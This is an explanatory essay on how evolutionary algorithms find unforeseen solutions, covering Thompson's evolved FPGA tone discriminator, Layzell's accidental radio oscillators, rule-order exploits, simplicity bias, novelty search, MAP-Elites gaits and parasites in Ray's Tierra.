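Evolving circuits on real hardware avoids the errors of simulated physics, so a circuit can't gain from forces or energy that don't exist. But it can use real physical effects that engineers normally keep out of their designs, and anything else in the laboratory that influences the measurement.

Engineers keep these effects out because they make a circuit hard to understand. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output quickly becomes fully high or fully low. Designers call these states 1 and 0 and ignore the voltages in between. Most digital circuits also have a clock, a regular pulse that makes each part wait until the gates before it have settled. Designers let a signal loop back to the gate it came from only in step with the clock. Under these rules, small differences in speed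 between transistors don't change the result.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, dropped these rules to see what evolution would do without them. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits.

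Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours in a simple logical function or pass signals straight through, or do both. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a genotype of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. The number of possible genotypes has 542 digits. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

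The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Both tones were square waves, which switch abruptly between high and low. The task would be easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought 100 cells could not perform the task.

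The population was 50 random strings. In each generation the best circuit survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. To score a circuit, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst:

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

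Only the size of the difference counts, so the output could be high for either tone. The constants k₁ (1/30,730.746) and k₂ (1/30,527.973) correct a small measurement error. A circuit that merely connects its input to its output is high half the time for both tones and should score zero, but the equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones. With equal constants, the search could not get past these useless circuits. The constants differ by less than 1 percent, so an error of about that size was enough to stop it.

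| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, with a score just above zero because of noise |
| 220 | Copies the input to the output, with a fast ripple on the high parts |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still copies 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still copies 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
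| 2,800 | Reversed: low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Looks perfect apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No more spikes |

The score allowed this gradual progress because it was based on the difference in average voltage between the two tones. A circuit that copies both tones averages 2.5 volts for each, so the difference is zero. By generation 1,100, the average was close to 5 volts for one tone and still about 2.5 for the other, a difference about half the largest possible. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and 1, failed.

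Each evaluation involved playing tones to a circuit for five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks. Thompson worked on another project in the meantime.

He had connected an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, to the output. He wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were acting as amplifiers connected in loops, with continuously changing voltages, rather than as logic gates. Selection kept whatever combination raised the score.

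### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. About half of the circuit lay on these paths. A program then picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's score again. If the circuit performed as well as before, the program left that cell fixed. Some cells had such a small effect that Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch an occasional spike. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells.

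Some of the cells that he couldn't hold constant without harming the circuit had no connected path to the output. Holding one of those in the top left corner constant had little effect, adding stray pulses or a short delay. Another, in the bottom right corner, was essential, although nothing used the result of its logical function. Two active connections did pass through this cell on their way to other cells.

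Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire affects another wire nearby. Electromagnetic coupling became the popular explanation. Lehman and colleagues repeat it in their collection of anecdotes, as does the forum user rkagerer, who also says the circuit had 37 gates.

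Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much more detailed analysis in 1999. They found that the output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low, and that the circuit could identify a tone from the length of a single high pulse, which lasts 500 microseconds for one tone and 50 for the other. The output settled on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

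The circuit responded to the length of the pulse although it was inactive for nearly all of it. Thompson and Layzell found no signal circulating during the pulse that could have kept time. The logic diagram showed that a high input breaks the feedback loops in most of the circuit within 20 nanoseconds, and the one remaining loop was inactive too. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. A detector they built on the chip for signals too short to see from outside also found nothing.

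They then traced the evolutionary run back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, although both had the same logic diagram. The mutations had changed only details that should not matter in a digital circuit, such as where a cell got an input that its function ignored.

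The final circuit worked in a similar way. When a pulse ended, one part began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differed between long and short pulses. The other parts turned this brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second stage in simulation and found that it depended on the exact time delays along the connections between the parts. The mysterious cells were all on or next to these connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells on the chip.

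So the seemingly disconnected cells fine-tune delays. Some of them may do this through electromagnetic coupling, since the analysis did not settle how a neighbouring cell changes a delay. But coupling is not an established explanation for how the circuit measures time.

Thompson and Layzell did not find out exactly how the circuit told the two tones apart. Something on the chip must be in a different state after 500 microseconds than after 50. Their best guess was that charge slowly changed in some parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. They ruled out heating and several other causes. Neither their simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips could distinguish the tones, which suggests that the effect depends on how the original chip was made.

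Despite this gap, they could conclude that the circuit is very unlikely to drift into new behaviour after running for a long time, because every high pulse resets the whole circuit to the same logical state.

The circuit did the intended task, so it counts as an unforeseen solution. Thompson had set up the experiment to let evolution use the chip's physics freely, so the details were more surprising than the general outcome.

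### How closely the circuit fitted its chip

During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and Thompson's final circuit worked perfectly over that whole range, although popular accounts also tend to say that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Its output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around the two tones.

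Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C by putting a 60-watt light bulb next to it, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. The temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, which was almost unavoidable because the circuit's timing depended only on the behaviour of its own components. The output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot, and jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the 1 kHz tone when it was cold.

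Thompson loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another worked perfectly.

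The original run had taken about 4,100 generations to perfect the circuit, so most of the design evidently carried over to the new region. Only a small adjustment to local conditions had to evolve again. Performance also fell when Thompson and Layzell loaded the circuit onto another chip of the same type.

### Oscillators and an accidental radio

Layzell wanted hardware that was easier to study than an FPGA. In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998), he points out that researchers can't choose an FPGA's basic components and that test equipment can reach only a small part of it. His alternative was a board of programmable switches, into which he could plug transistors or other components. The algorithm evolved the switch settings.

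*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how Layzell used this board to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. The target was a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but Layzell supplied no capacitors.

Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which a random network is extremely unlikely to meet. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, evolution couldn't get started. He therefore also rewarded the amplitude of the output, meaning the strength of the signal, even if the signal was just noise:

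fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and otherwise just a

Here a is the amplitude and f the frequency, both averaged over 20 samples in 2 milliseconds. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal. The constant k is set so that 25 kHz corresponds to 3 volts. The frequency meter gave a reading only when the signal exceeded 10 millivolts.

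Some invented examples show what this score favours. They assume that the formula counts amplitude in volts.

| Output | Amplitude term | Frequency term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 millivolts of noise, jumping between 2 and 20 kHz and averaging 10 kHz | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 20 millivolts picked up from outside, averaging 20 kHz and steady to within 10 percent | 0.02 | 2.16 | 2.18 |
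| 100 millivolts of steady oscillation at 25 kHz | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The amplitude term adds little to the score, but it makes a slightly better amplifier score higher than a slightly worse one. Once an amplifier's output is strong enough for the frequency meter to measure, the much larger frequency term starts to add to the score. The population can then improve by evolving circuits that oscillate or that amplify a steadier signal.

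Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. They were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target frequencies. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The radio signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a high score.

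Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio needs, so the circuits used the copper tracks on the board, connected to an open switch with an extremely high electrical resistance. When somebody held a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose. Layzell told Salon that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor" (*When machines breed*, 2004).

The radio was an exploit, since the task was to generate a signal and these circuits picked one up from the computers. Layzell had set the lower frequency limit at 60 Hz so that the equipment would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply for oscillation, but he hadn't considered interference from the computers.

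Detecting radio waves was also an untargeted ability, because no part of the score measured it. This interested Bird and Layzell most. They argue that a simulated evolving system can never acquire a truly new sense, because its programmer has to specify how each sensor responds to the environment. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a new sense, a chemical system that the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of solution, and Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day, he trained one system to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

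The argument is convincing for radio waves, which are absent from a simulator unless somebody puts them in. It is weaker as a general claim about surprise, because simulated creatures have found many interactions that their programmers wrote into the software without noticing.

In earlier experiments, some circuits had also come to depend on the measuring equipment. They stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because current had been flowing through it to ground. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed the explanation.

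Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. When Layzell loaded these circuits onto the board again, they worked with the iron on or off, but they failed if the switches were set in a different order during loading. The circuits apparently depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that was destroyed by the tiny electrical disturbance from unplugging the iron.

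The successful oscillators were also hard to explain. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance did not oscillate.

### Repeating the experiments on modern chips

Thompson's experiment was difficult to repeat for years because the manufacturer discontinued the type of chip he used. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, explain that the chip was unusual because the format of its configuration bits was published. Manufacturers later kept these formats secret. Evolving circuits directly on a chip became practical again after others worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

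Whitley and colleagues used 96 cells of this chip, also without a clock. They first evolved a circuit with large swings in its output, then an oscillator like one Thompson had made before his tone experiment. The oscillator's score was 1 divided by the difference between the target number of pulses and the number counted in one second. They did not attempt the tone discriminator in this paper.

The best oscillator reached the maximum score in about 75 generations, but in repeated measurements its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz. A circuit whose frequency varies can match the target frequency during its one-second test and miss it later. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a longer test might have produced a more stable circuit.

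The same circuit produced no output on two of three other chips of the same model. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original. When the original chip was heated to 62°C, its frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. After cooling to 7°C, the chip produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up again. Normal behaviour returned in both cases.

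Any unclocked circuit will vary somewhat between chips, so evolution doesn't account for all of this fragility. Whitley and colleagues built a simple oscillator by hand, with all the cells in a ring and no clock, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. The evolved circuit was far more sensitive to differences between chips.

A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a direct replication of the tone experiment on the iCE40, using software that could reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of earlier systems. The original result therefore did not depend on a peculiarity of Thompson's discontinued chip. Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) continued research on such circuits, also with FPGAs, in *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance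 of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*.

*Evolution in Materio* describes an experiment, loosely based on Thompson's, that evolved a discriminator in a physical material rather than a chip to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. At least one attempt succeeded, though not all did.

### Circuits for more than one chip and temperature

In 1996, Thompson had already proposed to remedy this fragility by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. This is the hardware counterpart of adding variation to a simulator.

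He later built a version of this apparatus, the Evolvatron, and described it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998). Gordon and Bentley summarise the results in *On Evolvable Hardware*. Thompson started from the final population of the tone experiment and let it evolve further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, power supply, electrical load, packaging and position on the chip. Some degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

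*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) describes a later experiment that again tested candidates under varied conditions but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuits did not have to use. According to Gordon and Bentley, the evolved circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation of the circuit behaved exactly like the real one. The experiment did not require a digital design, but varying the conditions and supplying a clock were enough for evolution to produce the kind of circuit that engineers build, presumably because digital circuits with a clock tolerate differences between chips so well. The circuit's internal signals were still unlike those of a conventional design, with many brief fluctuations.

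Adrian Stoica and his colleagues found that circuits evolved on hardware often failed in simulation, so they began testing some candidates of each generation on hardware and others in a simulator. A design had to work in both to last. On space missions, a circuit could instead evolve again when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes this approach for electronics that might face temperatures below −220°C or above 470°C, and Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) tested it on heated circuits in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*. With this approach, no single circuit has to work in all conditions, but the equipment must be able to measure the circuit's performance after something has gone wrong.

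Varying the tests does not always produce a general solution. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's success with an experiment by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers and so has only 64 possible inputs. Miller and Thomson tested candidates on a new random selection of these inputs in each generation, but no candidate multiplied all the numbers correctly. A circuit may need only a small adjustment to tolerate heat, whereas every line of a multiplication table contains information that the others don't.

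### A program that used its interpreter

Testing every input showed that Babak Hodjat's suspiciously short multiplexer programs were correct, but not how they managed with so few rules.

Lehman and colleagues report that the explanation was in the software that ran the rules, which checked them in a fixed order. The evolved programs relied on that order for part of their logic. A small multiplexer shows how a fixed order can reduce the number of rules needed. It has a selector S and two data inputs, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. The correct output is X when S is 0 and Y when S is 1. The second program below stops at the first rule that applies.

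| | Rules that are correct in any order | Rules checked from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If S is 0 and X is 1, answer 1 | If S is 0 and X is 1, answer 1 |
| 2 | If S is 1 and Y is 1, answer 1 | If S is 1 and Y is 1, answer 1 |
| 3 | If S is 0 and X is 0, answer 0 | Answer 0 |
| 4 | If S is 1 and Y is 0, answer 0 | |

Fixing the order of the rules saves more of them as the problem grows. A multiplexer with three selector bits and eight data inputs needs 16 rules if they have to be correct in any order, but only nine if the order is fixed. It has only 2,048 input combinations, so testing them all is quick. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for larger circuits. For a circuit with 80 inputs, an example that Gordon and Bentley use, it would take about 38 billion years at a million tests per second.

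The order in which the rules are checked affects the result but does not appear in the rules, just as the physics of the chip affected Thompson's circuit but does not appear in a logic diagram. Someone who read the third rule of the short program without knowing the order would call it a mistake, because "answer 0" is wrong for half of all inputs. If different software checked that rule first, the program would answer 0 every time.

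## How encoding and search method decide what is found

The fixed rule order explains how Hodjat's short programs could work, but longer programs that didn't rely on it would also have passed every test. When several solutions score well, which one a run finds depends partly on how many genotypes produce each solution, how well each survives mutation, and which candidates the algorithm keeps.

### Robots that spun toward the light

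Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would rediscover a textbook design, the two-wheeled robot in Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* that seeks light by always turning toward its brighter side. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots broadcast mutated copies of their control settings to their neighbours. A robot that had reached the lamp recently broadcast more often and was less likely to accept settings from others.

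Each controller had four weights, which were whole numbers from −8 to 7, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible settings. The only sensory input, s, was 1 if the left light sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise:

- left wheel speed = w₁s + b₁
- right wheel speed = w₂s + b₂

In many runs, the robot ended up following a looping path, always turning in the same direction, with s determining how tightly. Other robots corrected their heading by reversing in a small arc, and a few approached the lamp entirely in reverse.

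A robot turns toward its slower wheel, so it is possible to count how many settings produce each pattern of turning.

| Pattern of turning | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction whichever side is brighter | 45,800 | 70% |
| Toward the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| Away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10% |
| No turn in at least one of the two cases | 6,576 | 10% |

This is only a rough guide, because many robots that always turn the same way would never reach the lamp. But the textbook robot must also drive forward in both cases, which rules out more than half of its 6,580 settings. According to Lehman and colleagues, later analysis found that spinning fills an extremely large part of the search space. The textbook path fills a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between slight left and right turns.

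In 2002, Watson and colleagues offered this as only one possible explanation. Another was that looping simply worked better. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so the researchers had to slow down the textbook design to keep it from overshooting, while looping robots could drive faster. The evolved robots eventually reached the lamp more often than the hand-designed ones, but the comparison used only six runs of each, and Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution did better at 0.935. The experiment can't show whether looping evolved because it was common or because it worked well.

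### The first solution to appear

Suppose one solution fills 20 percent of the search space and another fills 0.1 percent. Blind sampling needs five draws on average to find the first and 1,000 to find the second. Draws that hit neither don't affect which is found first, so the chance of finding the common solution first is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001), or about 99.5 percent.

Selection can't favour a rare solution before it appears, even if it is better. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) demonstrated this in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* with biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins bred on a computer for *The Blind Watchmaker*. A genotype of nine whole numbers defines each figure. The researchers drew the figures for all 46,118,408 genotypes within a limited range and found that some figures were many orders of magnitude more common than others.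 They then simulated populations in which two improvements were possible. For a range of fitness values, the more common figure took over the population first, although the rarer one was fitter.

An evolutionary algorithm doesn't sample blindly, since offspring resemble their parents. Common solutions still have an advantage, as Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) found in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*. Their programs had six instructions, each of which combined two stored bits with AND, OR, NAND (the opposite of AND) or NOR (the opposite of OR). There are 200 possible instructions and so 200⁶, or 64 trillion, programs. But three input bits allow only 256 different functions. A random sample of a billion programs was very uneven:

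| What the program computes | Programs in the sample |
|---|---|
| Always false | Almost 109 million |
| The reverse of one input | 46 million |
| One input, reversed if the other two are both true | 772 |

The unevenness comes from unused instructions. If a function needs two instructions, there are up to 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways to fill the other four without changing the result. If it needs five, there are at most 200 ways to fill the last one.

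Hu and colleagues then ran guided searches. Each mutated one program for 2,000 steps and accepted a mutation only if the program's function remained at least as close to a target function. Many searches for the function in the last row ended with one of its eight outputs still wrong. The searches mostly approached it through two functions that had each appeared more than a million times in the sample, and seldom through equally close functions that had appeared 1,200 to 2,900 times.

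### Simplicity bias

The common functions in this experiment were also the simple ones. Typing at random in a programming language would produce a similar pattern. A text that repeats "01" 500 times is 1,000 characters long, but a 21-character instruction can print it. Random typing is far more likely to produce the instruction than the text.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this idea into a bound:

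P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen input, such as a genotype, produces the output x. K(x) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces x. No general method can calculate that length exactly, so it is estimated from how much a compression method shortens a description of x. The constants a and b depend on the encoding but not on x. The constant a is always positive and is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest value of K.

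For RNA molecules with 55 bases, a was 0.32, so ten extra units of complexity lower the highest possible probability by a factor of 2^3.2, or about nine. Thirty-one extra units lower it by a factor of almost 1,000.

The bound worked well for the shapes RNA folds into, a model of the daily biological clock, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plants. In the clock model, half of all inputs produced 2 percent of the outputs. Martin and colleagues found that biomorphs also follow the bound, and *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the idea to neural networks.

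The derivation requires many more inputs than outputs and a simple rule. Dingle and colleagues deliberately broke the second condition by using a 32 by 32 table of random numbers to turn inputs into outputs. Some outputs were still much more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The bias toward simple outputs was also much less clear for RNA molecules with only about ten bases. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) says that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias.

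The bound sets only a maximum, so a simple output can also be rare. There may also be so many complex outputs that random inputs usually produce one of them, even if each is unlikely. Before a run, the bound still suggests which of two possible outputs random genotypes will produce more often, even if nobody knows a or b. It doesn't account for selection.

### Selection for surviving mutation

Early users of genetic programming found that their programs accumulated useless code, a problem called bloat, and grew until the algorithm became extremely slow. *Going back to our roots* calls this growth ubiquitous in genetic programming.

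A rough example shows how much useless code can shield a program's offspring from harmful changes. Suppose two programs earn the same score and each has 20 working instructions, but one also has 20 useless instructions and the other has 180. Each offspring has one randomly chosen instruction changed, and any change to a working instruction ruins the offspring.

| Useless instructions | Offspring unharmed | Chance that a line of descent survives ten generations |
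|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 180 | 90% | 35% |

The longer program leaves more than 350 times as many working descendants after ten generations. This advantage depends on how the algorithm makes changes. Crossover typically replaces one branch of a program, however large the program is. If every instruction instead had a fixed chance of mutating, mutations would change the working code equally often in both programs.

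Bloat also slows later progress, because most changes fall on code that does nothing. In another experiment, researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, which people expected to improve the results. Instead, the organisms evolved to stop mutating. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage with fewer of them does better in the next few generations, but a lineage with none can't adapt.

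This advantage comes from copying with errors and need not be written into the fitness function, so a researcher who checks only that function for loopholes will miss it.

The rules for mutation can also produce features that look designed. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a small fin on its back that looked carefully placed. The fin was the remains of a large block that an early ancestor had gained at random. The block got in the way of swimming, but Krcah's software could never delete a body part, so mutations shrank the block to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

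### From an alien face to novelty search

Lehman and colleagues report that mutation is not lost when the search isn't forced to improve fitness in the short term. One way to remove that pressure is to stop rewarding progress toward a goal, an idea that came from a website for breeding pictures.

On Picbreeder, users choose the pictures they like, and the software combines and mutates the mathematical functions that draw them. Kenneth Stanley, who helped create the site, was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien face. He noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. Someone who had wanted a car from the start would have had little reason to choose an alien face. This gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, which he developed with Joel Lehman:

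1. The researcher chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour, such as the place where a robot stops, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.
2. The algorithm runs every candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares each behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier ones. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, where k is often 15.
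4. The most novel candidates become parents, and some behaviours go into the archive.
5. The cycle repeats until a candidate happens to solve the task.

Without an archive, the population can move to a new area and then return to an old one, because the old area counts as new again.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the robots, which had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal but separated from it by a wall. If robots are scored by how close they are to the goal, a robot in such a dead end does well, and one that has started along the right route may do worse.

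The invented figures below show how novelty changes the ranking.

| Where the robot stops | Distance to goal | Average distance to 15 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| In a dead end that many robots have reached | 20 | 2 |
| At the entrance to the dead end | 60 | 15 |
| In a corridor that few robots have reached | 90 | 40 |

Selection by distance favours the first robot, while novelty search favours the third. On the harder of the two mazes in Lehman and Stanley's original experiments, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal reached it in 3. Mazes of this kind are still a standard test, for example in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

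Novelty search works well in a maze because the floor is small enough to explore and the goal is somewhere on it. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that it works less well when there are very many possible behaviours. It also doesn't prevent exploits. If a simulator error threw a robot through a wall, the robot would land somewhere new and earn a high novelty score.

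### MAP-Elites and the robot that walked on its elbows

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, searches for varied candidates that perform well. The researcher chooses a score and some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell in a map. The algorithm starts with random candidates, then repeatedly picks a filled cell, mutates a copy of the candidate in it, and measures the offspring's features and score. The offspring goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

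In MAP-Elites, a slow, heavy robot competes only with robots of about the same height and weight, and its descendants can end up in a different cell of the map. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four high-scoring neural networks and found that the lines of descent often took long paths across the map. In that experiment, MAP-Elites also found better single solutions than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, though Mouret and Clune describe the data as preliminary.

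Antoine Cully and his colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They wanted a large collection of simulated gaits so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly try alternatives. The score was walking speed, and the six features were the fractions of time each foot touched the ground. If each fraction had five levels, the map would have 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

One cell was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. The team thought it would be impossible to fill, but MAP-Elites filled it with the gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. The robot could start on its feet because the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second. MAP-Elites kept this gait because it was the fastest one found that used no feet, whereas an ordinary search for the fastest gait would have discarded it unless it was among the fastest overall.

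In another project, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found a movement in which the arm pushed the box toward its own base and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and they held it firmly enough for the arm to carry it to many positions.

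### Impossible or just not found

In both cases, the researchers ruled out the usual method and assumed they had ruled out the result. The cell required only that the robot's feet stay off the ground, so the robot could still walk without using them. An outside force could still open the gripper, even though it could no longer open itself. To show that the arm couldn't grasp the box, the researchers would have had to consider every way of getting the box between its fingers.

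A filled cell proves that a behaviour is possible, at least in the simulator or on the robot that produced it. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no genotype produces the behaviour or because the search has failed to find one. Even a map with many filled cells may come from a narrow search. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best solutions in different cells probably lie in the same small part of the space of genotypes.

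Hu and colleagues' programs are simple enough to check. Seventeen of the 256 functions never appeared among their billion random programs. One of these is true when exactly two of the three inputs are true. They also sampled a billion programs of 5 to 20 instructions, and the shortest one they found for this function used eight working instructions. That would seem to put it out of reach of a six-instruction program. But at least one of their guided searches reached it, and it is possible to write such a program by hand. With inputs A, B and C, and storage places X and Y, these six instructions leave the right answer in X:

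1. Y = A AND B
2. X = C NAND Y
3. Y = C OR Y
4. X = X AND Y
5. Y = A OR B
6. X = X AND Y

If a billion randomly chosen programs all fail to compute the function, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about three programs in a billion compute it. Up to about 190,000 of the 64 trillion programs could still do so.

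## Artificial life: competition, stepping stones and tests

Artificial life systems often have no fitness function. A digital organism reproduces if its own code copies it, and much of its environment consists of other organisms. A change in one organism therefore changes the conditions for its neighbours, which can create ways of succeeding that nobody specified.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, an early system of this kind, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that long, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate organism, and all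 the organisms take turns on the processor.

When about 375 organisms have filled 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, mostly the oldest, although those that make many errors go sooner. Ray also made copying unreliable, so that one bit changes at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. These conditions are enough for natural selection, because organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants before the reaper deletes them.

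In ordinary machine code, an instruction to jump to another part of the program usually gives a numerical address. Ray borrowed a different method from molecular biology, where molecules find each other by their complementary shapes. In Tierra, a short pattern of 0s and 1s follows the jump instruction, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, with every 0 and 1 swapped. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100, so a jump instruction followed by 0011 finds it. The search can continue beyond the organism's own memory. Organisms could write only in their own memory, but they could read and run code anywhere.

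A single changed bit could produce a parasite. The pattern 1110 marks the ancestor's end, and 1100 marks the start of its copying routine. If the third digit of 1100 changes to 1, the two patterns match, and the organism measures its length only to the start of the routine. It then copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine. The offspring can still reproduce by finding and running a neighbour's, typically up to 200 to 400 instructions away. It also has fewer instructions to copy, which gives it an advantage over its host. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

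Parasites can't replace their hosts completely. When hosts become rare, the parasites' searches fail and the reaper removes them, and then the hosts recover. Other forms evolved in response to the parasites:

| Organism | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| First parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, and the first parasite soon dies out beside it |
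| Second parasite | 51 | Runs a neighbour's routine and can live alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar organisms |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social organisms and takes over the processor as control passes between them |

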